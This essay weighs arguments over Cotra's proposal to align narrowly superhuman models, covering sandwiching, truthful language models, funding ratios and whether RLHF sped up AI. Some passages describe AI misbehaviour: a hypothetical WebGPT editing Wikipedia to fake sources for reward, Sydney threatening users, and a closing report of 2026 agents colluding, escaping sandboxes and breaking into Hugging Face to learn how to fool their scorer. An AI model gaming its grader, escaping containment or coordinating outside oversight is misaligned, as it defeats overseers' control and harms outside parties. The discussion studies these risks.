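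Hubinger and Yudkowsky also thought the proposal relied too heavily on training models from the outside. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows where GPT-3's medical knowledge is or how to make GPT-3 apply it. He had more hope for research that would find this knowledge inside the model than for research into what feedback makes the model talk more sensibly about health. Hubinger thought the most valuable direction in standard machine-learning research was language model transparency, which tries to show what models are thinking and why. If they are right, a successful sandwiching experiment could still miss something important, because it might improve a model's answers without revealing how the model arrives at them.

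Cotra was interested in transparency but unsure how to pursue it. She doubted that existing tools, which examine a network much as a neuroscientist examines a brain, would work when a model uses concepts that people don't have. She rewrote her description of the challenge to emphasize human feedback less and leave the method more open.

### Testing a candidate solution

Other critics wanted the experiments tied more closely to theory. They argued that if researchers simply make models useful, much of their work will have no bearing on whether any particular solution to alignment would last. They thought researchers should instead take a proposed solution and design experiments that could confirm or refute it. Those who raised this with Cotra mostly had Christiano's ideas in mind, including iterated distillation and amplification.

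Cotra gave three reasons for not organising the whole field around testing proposed solutions. First, such testing is only one way the research could reduce risk, and she wanted to attract people who believed in none of the existing proposals. Second, few people understood Christiano's ideas well enough to design a good test of them, and funders and reviewers would struggle to tell whether a test was useful. Third, the ideas were still changing, and she saw a reasonable chance that the whole plan would look quite different within a year or two. She thought anyone who wanted to work with Christiano's ideas by testing them should do so in close collaboration with him.

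Her last reason soon looked prudent, because by the end of 2021 Christiano's group had recast its central problem as eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows. Yudkowsky had a more general reason to leave methods open. He wrote that about 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well, so a call for research should state the problem precisely and let people choose their own methods. This advice also counts against tying the field too closely to sandwiching.

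How much value the critics would lose under Cotra's approach depends on what share of the research's value comes from finding or testing a lasting solution. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, estimated that share at a third to three quarters, while others put it above 90%. Some people argued for the higher figure because they expected practical know-how and better assistants to come about anyway. Cotra replied that a lasting solution probably would too, and that researchers could speed up or improve all three.

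Suppose that progress toward a lasting solution makes up a share s of a general project's value, and that such progress is the only value of a project focused on testing one solution. The focused project is then worth more than the general one if it contributes more than 1/s times as much to the lasting solution.

| Share of the value in a lasting solution | How much more productive the focused project must be |
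|---|---|
| One third | 3 times |
| Three quarters | 1.33 times |
| Nine tenths | 1.11 times |

At the top of Cotra's range, a focused project needs to be only a third more productive, which seems achievable for an experiment designed for the purpose. The true threshold is probably even lower, because almost any experiment with human feedback yields some know-how. Her estimate alone therefore doesn't answer the critics. Her case depends more on the shortage of people who can design or judge such tests, which should ease as the theories become clearer.

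David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, suggested testing ideas in small artificial models instead. For example, researchers could build a toy system that holds information it doesn't reveal, and look for ways to extract it. This would cost far less than working with a large model. The results would also be easier to interpret, because a method can work on a large model for many reasons other than the idea behind it. Cotra preferred to practise on something as close to the real problem as possible, since a solution might depend on details of how large models behave. Krueger answered that the approaches complement each other, and that a good paper often demonstrates an effect in a simple setting before showing it on real data. That seems right, and it would suit sandwiching well. Researchers could first check that a form of help works on a toy problem with a known answer, then test whether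 it still works with real people and a large model.

### Why not just stop models doing bad things?

One might also ask why safety researchers should make models more helpful. They could instead train models never to lie, never to use racist slurs or never to misclassify anything confidently. All of these are obviously connected to safety, and the long-term aim is to prevent a very bad outcome.

Cotra also wanted to see more of this work, but she didn't think it was more relevant to long-term risk. People can usually recognise a slur, so a project to eliminate slurs gives researchers no practice in supervising what they can't judge. She thought the problems most like the long-term one might appear only when researchers try to get excellent performance out of a model. She also doubted that reliability was neglected. It already had a larger academic field than alignment, and although companies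 can choose tasks for which they have experts or an automatic score, whatever they sell must work reliably. People also work on reliability for many reasons, so she thought it would be hard to build a community within that field around long-term risk.

Her argument has less force against research on truthfulness, because whether a false statement is easy to recognise depends on its subject. Hilton compares this research with a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which was training a model to continue stories without ever describing an injury, in order to test methods for making failures extremely rare. Readers can generally tell whether somebody in a story gets hurt, but they may well be unable to tell whether a claim about drug interactions is false. A project that tries to eliminate negligent falsehoods therefore needs better supervision as well as greater reliability.

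This is part of Hilton's case for the target in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He also mentions an argument, from work on eliciting latent knowledge, that eliminating negligent falsehoods would in some sense be enough to align AGI in general. Roughly, if people could count on a system's answers, they could ask it which actions they would approve of after long reflection, and have it act accordingly. If this argument works, truthfulness is hardly a narrow goal. But the argument assumes that the system answers truthfully about matters far beyond anything people can check, and today's tests don't come close to that.

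### Choosing projects by output or by method

Much of the disagreement so far concerns how to choose projects, and Hilton's distinction between output-driven and method-driven research makes it easier to describe. He notes that many projects mix the two. A team might choose to summarise books because that is a good test of splitting a task into parts, which is a method-driven choice, and then do whatever it takes to produce good summaries. Hilton proposes to choose a more ambitious goal, such as a truthful assistant, and let it determine a whole series of projects. He lists advantages on both sides:

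| Output-driven research | Method-driven research |
|---|---|
| Projects build on one another, because the goal stays the same | Researchers reconsider their goals more often, so they are less likely to lose sight of alignment |
| It is better for testing basic assumptions and discovering methods | It is better for improving a given method step by step |
| It produces more infrastructure and know-how | It answers more of the questions that theorists have |
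| It leads more naturally to policy work and direct benefits to society | It is less likely to repeat what others would have done anyway |

Two hypothetical teams want people without medical training to supervise a model's health advice. The output-driven team starts with ratings, finds that the raters miss errors, and adds references. If the references don't help enough, it tries debate, and if that fails too, it tries something else. It may end up with a good adviser without knowing why debate failed. The method-driven team tests whether debate helps lay people judge health advice, and picks questions that will give a clear result. If debate fails, this team can tell theorists what it learned, but it has no adviser.

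WebGPT's references are an example of what the output-driven approach can produce. They depended on web search, which a strict alignment researcher might have left out because it makes a model more capable. Hilton cites the references as a reason to tolerate some work on capabilities.

He calls the worry that his proposal is too output-driven "pretty reasonable", and thinks that keeping some of the method-driven mindset largely addresses it. He also writes that method-driven projects such as sandwiching may well be the most valuable experimental projects to add at present, because researchers have targeted them so carefully. He defends output-driven work as a longer-term investment that suits people who thrive on practical problems, and recommends doing some of each. He therefore accepts much of Hubinger's view about what the next project should be.

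Hilton thinks that disagreements about the right balance often reflect deeper ones, perhaps about which dangers matter. Someone who worries mainly about AI systems that seek power against people's wishes has reason to test methods designed to prevent that. Hilton considers this the best-described threat, but he thinks it probably leaves out a large part of the risk in the move to an economy based on AI. He expects practice on a problem with a similar structure to be more useful against dangers that nobody has yet described well. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can test a method against a danger they can't describe. Hilton therefore has to rely on the similarity between a truthful assistant and an aligned AGI, which a critic may find superficial.

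They may also disagree about how hard alignment is. If fairly simple methods will do, it makes sense to practise using them. If they will solve only part of the problem, trying them shows which part is left. But if alignment requires deep new ideas, practical experience with simple methods is worth much less, and theory is worth more. Wentworth leaned towards this last view. He put an 80% chance on major conceptual progress being necessary to solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over between subjects. He still thought the experiments were worth doing, because even failures might lead to some of that progress. Cotra thought it was too early to say whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard, because so little effort had gone into it.

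Hilton was very uncertain about the difficulty and found both theory and practice attractive. He later moved into theoretical research. That fits his uncertainty, but one person's career is weak evidence about which kind of work the field needs more. Before the move, he had written that truthful models would be an especially good investment if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) was 10 to 40 years away, arrived gradually and resembled modern deep learning, and if alignment didn't need vastly more theory. He was writing in January 2022, so transformative AI before 2032 would fall outside his range. For anyone who expects it that soon, a long-term investment in know-how has less time to be useful, and the case for well-aimed tests of particular methods is stronger.

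### Where the incentives lead

Cotra saw the work's practicality as one of its main attractions. She thought a good software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months and start contributing. She also thought funders could judge its results more easily than those of conceptual research, which tries to work out with pen and paper what the problem is and how to solve it. She imagined that the field might eventually make up a constant share of all machine-learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%.

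Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who commented on the proposal, supported more experiments but saw a serious problem in these attractions. If practical work brings more prestige, better job prospects and recognition from a larger community, he argued, newcomers will all choose it, and their experiments will gradually shift from aligning advanced AI to whatever problems experiments happen to solve. Cotra had hoped the field would become healthier as people came to agree on what they were doing. Shimi thought it was far too early for that, because researchers who agree on a problem stop asking whether it is the right one. He added that if advanced AI arrives soon, the field may have time to try only one or two shared approaches.

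Cotra hadn't asked conceptual researchers to switch to practical work. She told Hubinger that it was a baseline, and that people who thought they had a better idea should pursue it for at least a couple of years and come back if it went badly. Christiano thought his own conceptual work was a better use of his time than this research, and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the same about his. But both were established researchers with ideas of their own. Newcomers have less evidence about whether they can do better than the baseline, so they are more likely to choose whichever work has jobs available.

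Opinions about the proposal also tended to match people's existing work. Cotra found that researchers who trained large neural networks were the most enthusiastic, and often considered this the best work they personally could do, while most conceptual researchers were less excited. Researchers in both groups may have known what they were good at, but the pattern is still a reason not to put much weight on how many people in either group approved.

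Wentworth also predicted that practical research would drift toward projects that relied entirely on human feedback. He expected these projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because such training makes a model's output look good to people, including investors and other engineers. Cotra replied that machine-learning researchers would be more impressed by a successful sandwiching experiment than by another model trained on ratings. Wentworth partly agreed, but said that making something look impressive is much easier than solving a hard problem.

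About 20 months later, a reviewer of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* reported that little sandwiching work had followed, while "a small cottage industry" had grown up around using human feedback to train language models for various tasks. The main follow-up the reviewer knew of was work by Sam Bowman's research group on artificial sandwiching, which avoids some of the difficulties of working with human participants. The reviewer, who liked the proposal, thought that researchers had little interest in handicapping a model to understand it better, but that the work might just need more time.

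This is one person's impression from late 2022, but it fits Wentworth's prediction better than Cotra's. People took up the part of the programme that produced useful models quickly and mostly left the part that required them to do without experts. The impression gives weaker support to Shimi's fear that practical work would draw people away from theory, because the people who trained models on human ratings passed over a harder experiment, and many of them might never have considered conceptual research.

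## Would companies do this work anyway, and does it speed up AI development?

Researchers quickly adopted learning from human feedback because it made models more useful, and companies can sell useful models. Critics therefore argue that if companies want models people can rely on, they will pay for the research themselves, so donors and safety researchers add little by funding or doing it. Critics also object that if the research makes models easier to sell, it may attract money that speeds up AI development and leaves less time to make advanced systems safe.

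These two objections weaken each other. Research is replaceable to the degree that others would have done it anyway, and the more replaceable it is, the less it can speed up AI development. If a company would have made a discovery a month later, a safety researcher who makes it first can't have brought AI forward by much more than a month.

If a company might have done exactly the same project anyway, the project matters less, but that can't by itself make a good project harmful, because it reduces the good and the harm by the same proportion. Suppose a project does 10 units of good by making AI safer and 4 units of harm by speeding it up. If there is a 75% chance that a company would otherwise have done the same thing, the project adds, on average, only 2.5 units of good and 1 unit of harm.

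It can do so if companies would have done only part of the work. If they would have developed what makes the model sell but not what helps people supervise it, the project keeps its 10 units of good and does almost no harm. If they would have worked out the supervision anyway and the project only sped up the product, it does 4 units of harm and almost no good. Proponents therefore have to show that their work adds something companies would leave out.

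### What would companies leave out?

Cotra accepted that her proposal overlapped with what a company might want, but gave three ways the work would differ. Her researchers would try to get more out of a model of a fixed size, while a company can often improve its results most cheaply by making the model larger. They would look for tasks that are hard to supervise, while a company prefers tasks where it can profit by matching human examples, or where a program can calculate the score. And they would want methods that work across subjects and on much larger models, while a company can settle for rules its engineers write for one product, as makers of self-driving cars often do.

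Sandwiching shows the difference most clearly. A company that wants good medical answers can hire doctors to rate them, so it has no obvious commercial reason to find out whether people without medical knowledge could do as well.

Cotra guessed in 2021 that projects using human demonstrations or feedback received hundreds of millions of dollars a year at most, and that other alignment research received tens of millions. Most commercial money went into specific applications or into making general models larger. She suspected that companies were running very few projects like the ones she proposed, if any. Her example was the work on summaries, which Christiano led because he was worried about long-term risk. She thought a comparable paper might well have taken another year or so to appear without him. A year's head start can be valuable, but this is a much weaker claim than saying nobody else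 would have done the work.

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton called replaceability a valid concern and admitted that it applied more to his proposal than to Cotra's, because building a whole assistant looks more like product development. He still thought his proposal differed enough from product development. He would not have expected a team interested only in capabilities to rely nearly as much on human feedback as WebGPT did, and he thought people outside the alignment community were unlikely to work on negligent falsehoods in the near future.

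### What companies did

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, having trained it with human feedback, and the method soon became standard in commercial assistants. This makes two of Cotra's differences look weaker. First, OpenAI made ChatGPT by training GPT-3.5 further, which probably took fairly little computing, rather than by building a larger model. Second, learning from human feedback is a general method, whereas Cotra expected companies to rely on hand-written rules and tricks for each product. A procedure that had improved summaries of Reddit posts also worked for a product that answers questions about anything.

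The difference in the choice of tasks has held up better. Sandwiching experiments were still rare 20 months after Cotra proposed them, while work on human feedback had multiplied. This may change, because companies whose models outperform their raters will have the commercial reason to study scalable oversight that *Safetywashing* describes. But they will have less reason to run the careful experiments without experts that show whether the oversight works.

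Hilton's forecast has been less accurate. By 2025, OpenAI researchers were explaining why language models guess instead of admitting that they don't know, and the company was presenting fewer wrong answers as an advantage of its new models. Many such guesses are negligent falsehoods by Hilton's definition. One could defend the forecast on the grounds that three years is no longer the near future, or that OpenAI employed alignment researchers, including Hilton. But a funder deciding today could not assume that companies will ignore the problem.

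Companies have more incentive, though, to fix the falsehoods that people notice. A customer who catches an assistant inventing a court case may stop paying for it, but neither customers nor raters have reason to object to bad medical advice if they can't tell that it is bad. Proponents can therefore most easily claim that their research adds something when it targets falsehoods that people miss.

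OpenAI has also shown that a company may take up the long-term problem and then drop it. When Christiano left at the start of 2021, Jan Leike took over his team. In July 2023, OpenAI put Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. This counts against the objection that companies will do this research anyway, but it doesn't show that OpenAI stopped all such research, because some of the staff continued in other teams.

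### Does it matter who does the work, and when?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and argued that even replaceable research can be worth doing. He had always expected someone to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) eventually, but he wanted it sooner so that researchers could start on the problems it would leave unsolved.

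Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in his worry that people would misjudge the consequences of what an AI system did. More ambitious methods such as debate need the same components as simple training on human judgements, above all a way to learn a reward from a judge whose time is expensive. Christiano thought it would be hard to make progress on those methods before anyone had got the simple one to work.

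In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a reader argued that Christiano's work was neutral overall if others would have developed the method anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have, because it made AI more capable. Christiano rejected both claims. By the first argument, he wrote, making language models larger wouldn't bring AGI any closer either, since somebody else would have done it anyway. He held that most scientists and engineers make a difference mainly by getting things done sooner. To the second claim, he replied that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the work's benefits.

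Christiano's logic is sound, but the head start was worth less than he had hoped. He had expected debate, and methods that split a task into parts, to start giving interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the scale they needed by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work did poorly on GPT-3 and began to succeed only with later models. A critic could say that safety researchers should have waited for others to develop human feedback and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale. Christiano considers this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work.

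Cotra cared less about the timing than about who would do the research. She wrote that an engineer who uses human feedback to improve Facebook's news feed is unlikely to spend a whole career asking what the work implies for advanced AI. Someone who took up the same method because of the long-term risk would keep trying to make the experiments more like the eventual problem and talk to theorists.

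She also doubted that a crowded field is always a worse place to work. In a nearly empty one, newcomers have nobody to learn from, and experienced researchers have nobody to hire and no audience for their results. Each new person may therefore add more than the last as the field grows, until returns begin to fall. In 2021 she thought experimental alignment research was still around the stage where each new person adds more.

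The field can hardly be empty now. The Alignment Project, a funding programme that the British government launched in July 2025, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for its first round and funded 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A newcomer in 2026 can find colleagues and supervisors, so the field's emptiness is now a much weaker reason to enter it. The number of applications also suggests that many people would do alignment research if someone paid them, so funders can probably add more than an individual researcher can.

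### The hundred-to-one argument

Cotra replied to the worry about acceleration mainly by comparing spending. In 2021, she estimated that spending on AI as a whole was tens of billions of dollars a year, about 100 times the spending on the kind of alignment research she was proposing. At that ratio, an extra dollar for the research would have to draw about $100 into AI development to increase spending on both by the same proportion.

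To derive this, let A be the yearly spending on AI and S the yearly spending on alignment research. An extra dollar raises S by a fraction 1/S. If it also attracts k dollars of investment in AI, it raises A by a fraction k/A. The two fractions are equal when

k = A/S

With A at $30 billion and S at $300 million, k is 100. Cotra thought this much leverage unlikely. Most people who try to multiply their spending by 100 fail, and the researchers she had in mind wouldn't be trying. Investors were already excited about AI, and companies were working hard to excite them further. Some of the researchers would displace people who would have done similar work for profit. The researchers could also be careful about how they presented their results, and might even shift some money from making models larger to making existing ones more helpful.

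The ratio depends on what counts as alignment spending (S). A ratio of 100 requires S to be hundreds of millions of dollars, which was Cotra's upper estimate for all work with human feedback, including commercial work. If S includes only the tens of millions that she thought went to other alignment research, the ratio is closer to 1,000.

The calculation also says nothing about how much good or harm the extra money does. A critic may think that a 1% increase in AI spending does far more harm than a 1% increase in alignment spending does good. If it does h times as much, the project breaks even at

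k = A/(S × h)

| Harm from 1% more AI spending, compared with the good from 1% more alignment spending | AI investment per alignment dollar at which good and harm are equal, if A/S is 100 |
|---|---|
| Half as large | $200 |
| Equal | $100 |
| Five times as large | $20 |
| Twenty times as large | $5 |

Cotra was not fully convinced that faster AI development would be bad on balance, since so much depends on who holds power and what state the world is in when advanced AI arrives. On that view, h may be close to zero, and the project would almost certainly be justified. Someone who thinks alignment research mostly lacks ideas and AI development mostly lacks money will choose a high h, and may reject a project that attracts only a few dollars for each dollar it spends.

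Comparing proportions makes sense if an extra billion dollars matters less in a large industry than in a small one, which is probably true of spending on AI in general. But it has the awkward consequence that the test becomes easier to pass as the imbalance between AI spending and alignment spending gets worse. A project that draws in $200 for every dollar fails when AI spending is 100 times alignment spending and passes when it is 500 times, even though the project attracts the same amount of money in both cases.

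Another problem with the calculation is that it measures research by its cost. A new technique's effect on AI development depends on what other people can do with it, and a cheap technique may remove the one fault that keeps a powerful model off the market. Cotra came close to this point when she admitted that exciting demonstrations are much more likely to attract investment than written arguments. This made her somewhat less enthusiastic about her proposal, though largely out of deference to colleagues who worried about it more. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton similarly writes that truthful models are economically valuable, that Cotra's calculation still holds, and that researchers should be especially careful about what they publish and release.

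### ChatGPT as a test case

ChatGPT is the best available test of this worry, because it used a technique that safety researchers helped develop and became an enormous commercial success. The bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users within two months of launch, faster than any earlier consumer application.

In his essay, published around the end of those two months, Christiano argued that human feedback was not yet very important to AI companies' income. Companies could train a model to imitate good examples, which worked nearly as well, and fix the most obvious faults by cruder means. Feedback would matter more over time, but by then others would certainly develop it. He guessed that his work at OpenAI, including some on early language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days and put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the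 top ten.

A commenter found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. They thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. They estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and they attributed at least half of that effect to human feedback.

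Christiano thought other things mattered more. OpenAI had made ChatGPT very easy to try and had designed it to talk to ordinary users, whereas its earlier models were mainly for software developers. The public also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and would have found out by the time GPT-4 appeared. He believed OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations.

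His evidence was that he had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained the earlier one, text-davinci-002, by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates chosen examples, and the later one, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. But other readers pointed out that the earlier model had apparently imitated outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so it had learned from human feedback too. The comparison therefore can't measure the effect of human feedback as a whole, though it may show that reinforcement learning added little to the effect of the ratings. The two models may also have had different pretraining data.

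The commenter later offered evidence for the other side: Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for threatening and insulting its users. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback. If so, the commenter argued, the technique determined whether a company could sell the product. Another participant answered that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained the model, so the example is weak evidence for either view. One reader guessed that reinforcement learning might do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent its terrible ones, which matter a great deal to a large company afraid of bad publicity. That would make both Christiano and the commenter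 partly right.

Christiano and the commenter came closer to agreement about investment. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, a broad count including internal spending by companies such as Google. They thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that successful products explained half of that variation. Successful products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that amount. Once he saw how much the total included, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2% to 5%.

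They still disagreed about what this had done to the arrival of AGI:

| Estimate | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| Christiano, for a rise of 2–5% in AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano, if the rise lasts a single year | Less than a week |
| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT as a whole | 1–4 weeks |
| The commenter, for the release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

The commenter's figure is higher partly because they expected the new money to go to companies aiming directly at AGI, where they thought a dollar would have three to five times the usual effect. They also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the competition between companies. They worried most about the number of companies in the race, and thought governments would find AI harder to regulate once Google and Microsoft had committed so much to it.

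Christiano objected to assigning credit this way. If ChatGPT is credited with $10 billion, then GPT-3, Microsoft's decision to invest in OpenAI and many other causes deserve similar amounts, and the total may far exceed all the variation in AI investment. He then noticed a flaw in his objection, which is that when causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² equals 100². Another reader added that credit can exceed the total when causes depend on each other. If neither of two founders would have started a company alone, each can truly say that it wouldn't exist without them. So ChatGPT could have had a $10 billion effect, but the exchange doesn't establish that it did.

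This claim, if true, would be a problem for Cotra's argument. If the early research on human feedback cost less than $50 million, it would have drawn in $5 billion (half of $10 billion), or more than $100 for every dollar spent, which she had thought unlikely. The research might still pass her test, because $5 billion was only 1% to 2.5% of the commenter's total, and it may well have raised progress in alignment by a larger percentage. But anyone who uses her argument after ChatGPT has to defend the comparison of proportions and can no longer dismiss high leverage as far-fetched.

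The figure must then be reduced by an unknown amount, because others might have done the same work anyway. Christiano thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have used human feedback or something equally good without him. The commenter replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him it would speed up commercial AI. The commenter wanted an example of a laboratory with no ties to Christiano or OpenAI developing the method independently. Anthropic had the method, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Other large developers adopted it after ChatGPT's commercial success, so we can't infer from their adoption when they would have found it on their own.

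Christiano also questioned whether safety researchers should want to keep AI less useful. He compared this to lobbying against a simpler tax code in the hope that people who find taxes painful will vote for lower ones. If models can do more than people realise, investment may be lower for a while and then rise abruptly when people find out. He would rather companies were already spending $10 billion on training than $1 billion when transformative AI arrives, because that would leave less room for a sudden increase. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have models that are close to being dangerous. He also didn't think it would do major harm if an awakening like the one ChatGPT caused came a week earlier, because people were doing so little in any week of 2018 to reduce the risks from AI. One reader doubted that people would use more advanced systems wisely,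 since those systems help reckless developers as much as careful ones.

Another complaint was that human feedback covers up problems. A model that has learned to avoid looking bad may give a company a false sense of security, whereas visible failures might have forced it to look for a deeper fix. Christiano thought this was too hopeful about companies, since they had other superficial fixes to try and could adopt human feedback whenever the failures became embarrassing. Researchers who want to study the problems directly can still train models without human feedback.

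### The sums in 2026

Nobody knows the current ratio of AI spending to alignment spending, because AI developers don't publish what they spend on alignment internally. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company as investing "heavily" in alignment and safety research, which could mean tens of millions of dollars or billions. Money from governments, charities and corporate donors is easier to trace. Much of it appears in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of funders, though many of the figures in it are estimates.

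The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked when she wrote her proposal. In 2026 it made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution (Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). Resolution will receive $52 million of this only if it hires well and needs the computing (Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Companies also contribute. Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI developers use, has promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years (The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*).

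| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | About $350 million in 2026, projected from the first half of the year | Reducing risks from AI |
| Coefficient Giving, to Resolution only | $160 million, partly conditional | Alignment research |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026 | AI safety and welfare, animal welfare and other causes |
| Nvidia | $50 million a year, in computing | AI safety and security research in Britain |
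| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million in 2026 | Mostly extinction risk from AI |
| The Alignment Project | £27 million in total, or about $36 million | Alignment research |

These amounts add up to about $740 million if we take the top of each range. That total is too high in some ways, because it treats grants that may last several years as one year's spending, includes work on policy and other causes, and may count money twice when one funder gives through another. But it also leaves out Coefficient Giving's other grants and whatever the OpenAI Foundation spends on AI safety out of the $1 billion it plans to give to all its causes in 2026. A reasonable rough figure for AI safety in the broad sense seems to be $1 billion a year.

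Only a fraction of this money pays for research on truthfulness or scalable oversight. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research and listed 21 areas. Truthfulness was not one of them, and oversight came up mainly in two, one on testing methods such as debate and the other on models that trick their human raters.

If safety spending is $1 billion, Cotra's ratio of 100 implies AI spending of at most $100 billion. The commenter's estimate for 2023 was already two to five times that, so the ratio is between 200 and 500 even when today's safety spending is compared with 2023 AI investment. It rises to between about 1,000 and 2,500 if only the Resolution grant and the Alignment Project count as alignment research. Large technology companies have also greatly increased their spending on data centres since 2023. Cotra predicted that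 AI spending would grow faster than alignment spending, at least in the short term, and it probably has. By her test, a dollar of alignment research may now have to attract several hundred dollars of AI investment before it increases AI spending by the same proportion as alignment spending.

The funding figures also bear on Christiano's hope that useful AI would alert people to its risks. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors are long established in the field, and the bulletin's author sees little money so far from people who became concerned because of the rise of AI. Governments and companies have responded more. The British, Canadian and Australian governments back the Alignment Project, as do Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. But most of this support took years to arrive, while ChatGPT brought in commercial money within months.

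Developers' own safety spending could still bring the ratio back down to 100, but even against AI investment in 2023, it would have to be between $1 billion and $4 billion a year, on top of the $1 billion from outside. Resolution describes its $160 million as a way to put rigorous alignment research on a "(closer to) even footing" with the leading laboratories, which suggests that the laboratories have considerably more resources. Its head, Geoffrey Irving, is in a good position to judge, since he led OpenAI's first team on human feedback for language models before Christiano took it over.

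## Does letting models use the internet make the research dangerous?

WebGPT, the question-answering model that Hilton helped build at OpenAI, could read live web pages both during and after training. Critics worry about what such a model might do while it looks for an answer. If researchers get used to letting models act outside a closed environment, they may keep doing so once the models are dangerous. Hilton described this as the worry that AI will be "let out of the box".

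### Why WebGPT had a browser

A web browser gave the model in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) more information and supplied references that helped people rate its answers. The researchers trained the model mostly on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model searched with Bing, followed links and quoted passages, which the browser saved for the raters. Raters agree more often when judging whether quotations support an answer than when judging whether a claim is true, because clear instructions are easier to write for the first task.

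In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best model's answer to one written by a person using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, 54% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 21% for the best model that Lin and colleagues had tested.

Nakano and colleagues also considered how live access could go wrong. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. If it did this by chance during reinforcement learning, the answer would probably score highly because it looked well sourced, and training would make the behavior more common.

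*WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback* describes the risk as very low because the model could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. A capable enough system might find a way around those limits, but WebGPT was far less capable than that. The paper argues that as models improve, developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof that web access is safe, even during training. It suggests "tripwire" tests to detect early whether a model is exploiting its access.

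### Hilton's replies

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton took the objection seriously but thought the case for it was weak. More capable models need less access to the outside world to cause harm, so mild restrictions do little for safety. He thought severe restrictions would hinder research more than researchers could justify.

He wanted researchers to assess the risk of unintended behaviour conservatively before each experiment, and to monitor the model. He thought early exposure with those precautions was an advantage in the short term, because risks would come to light while the stakes were low, organisations would learn to evaluate them, and researchers would set good precedents.

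If the danger proved greater than he thought, researchers could study truthful AI in ways that involve less contact with the outside world. The later honesty experiments with MASK, for example, didn't need a browser.

Hilton also discussed a more specific version of the objection. There may be a period when AI can do serious damage but can't yet escape from a sandbox, which is a closed computing environment. Sandboxes would protect people during that period only if developers still used them, and research like WebGPT might have led developers to get used to working without them. Hilton didn't find this persuasive, though he was interested in hearing a better version.

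His one exception was tasks that require side effects in the real world, which he thought researchers should think carefully about before training models on them. Booking a flight, for example, requires a model to change something outside itself, whereas it can answer a question about flights just by reading.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes without internet access, and left out the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The models, working as agents that took long series of actions on their own, escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

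OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. One was Cotra, who by then worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The investigators' account is incomplete because they had to use AI tools they considered unreliable for much of the reading, and because OpenAI limited the period they examined.

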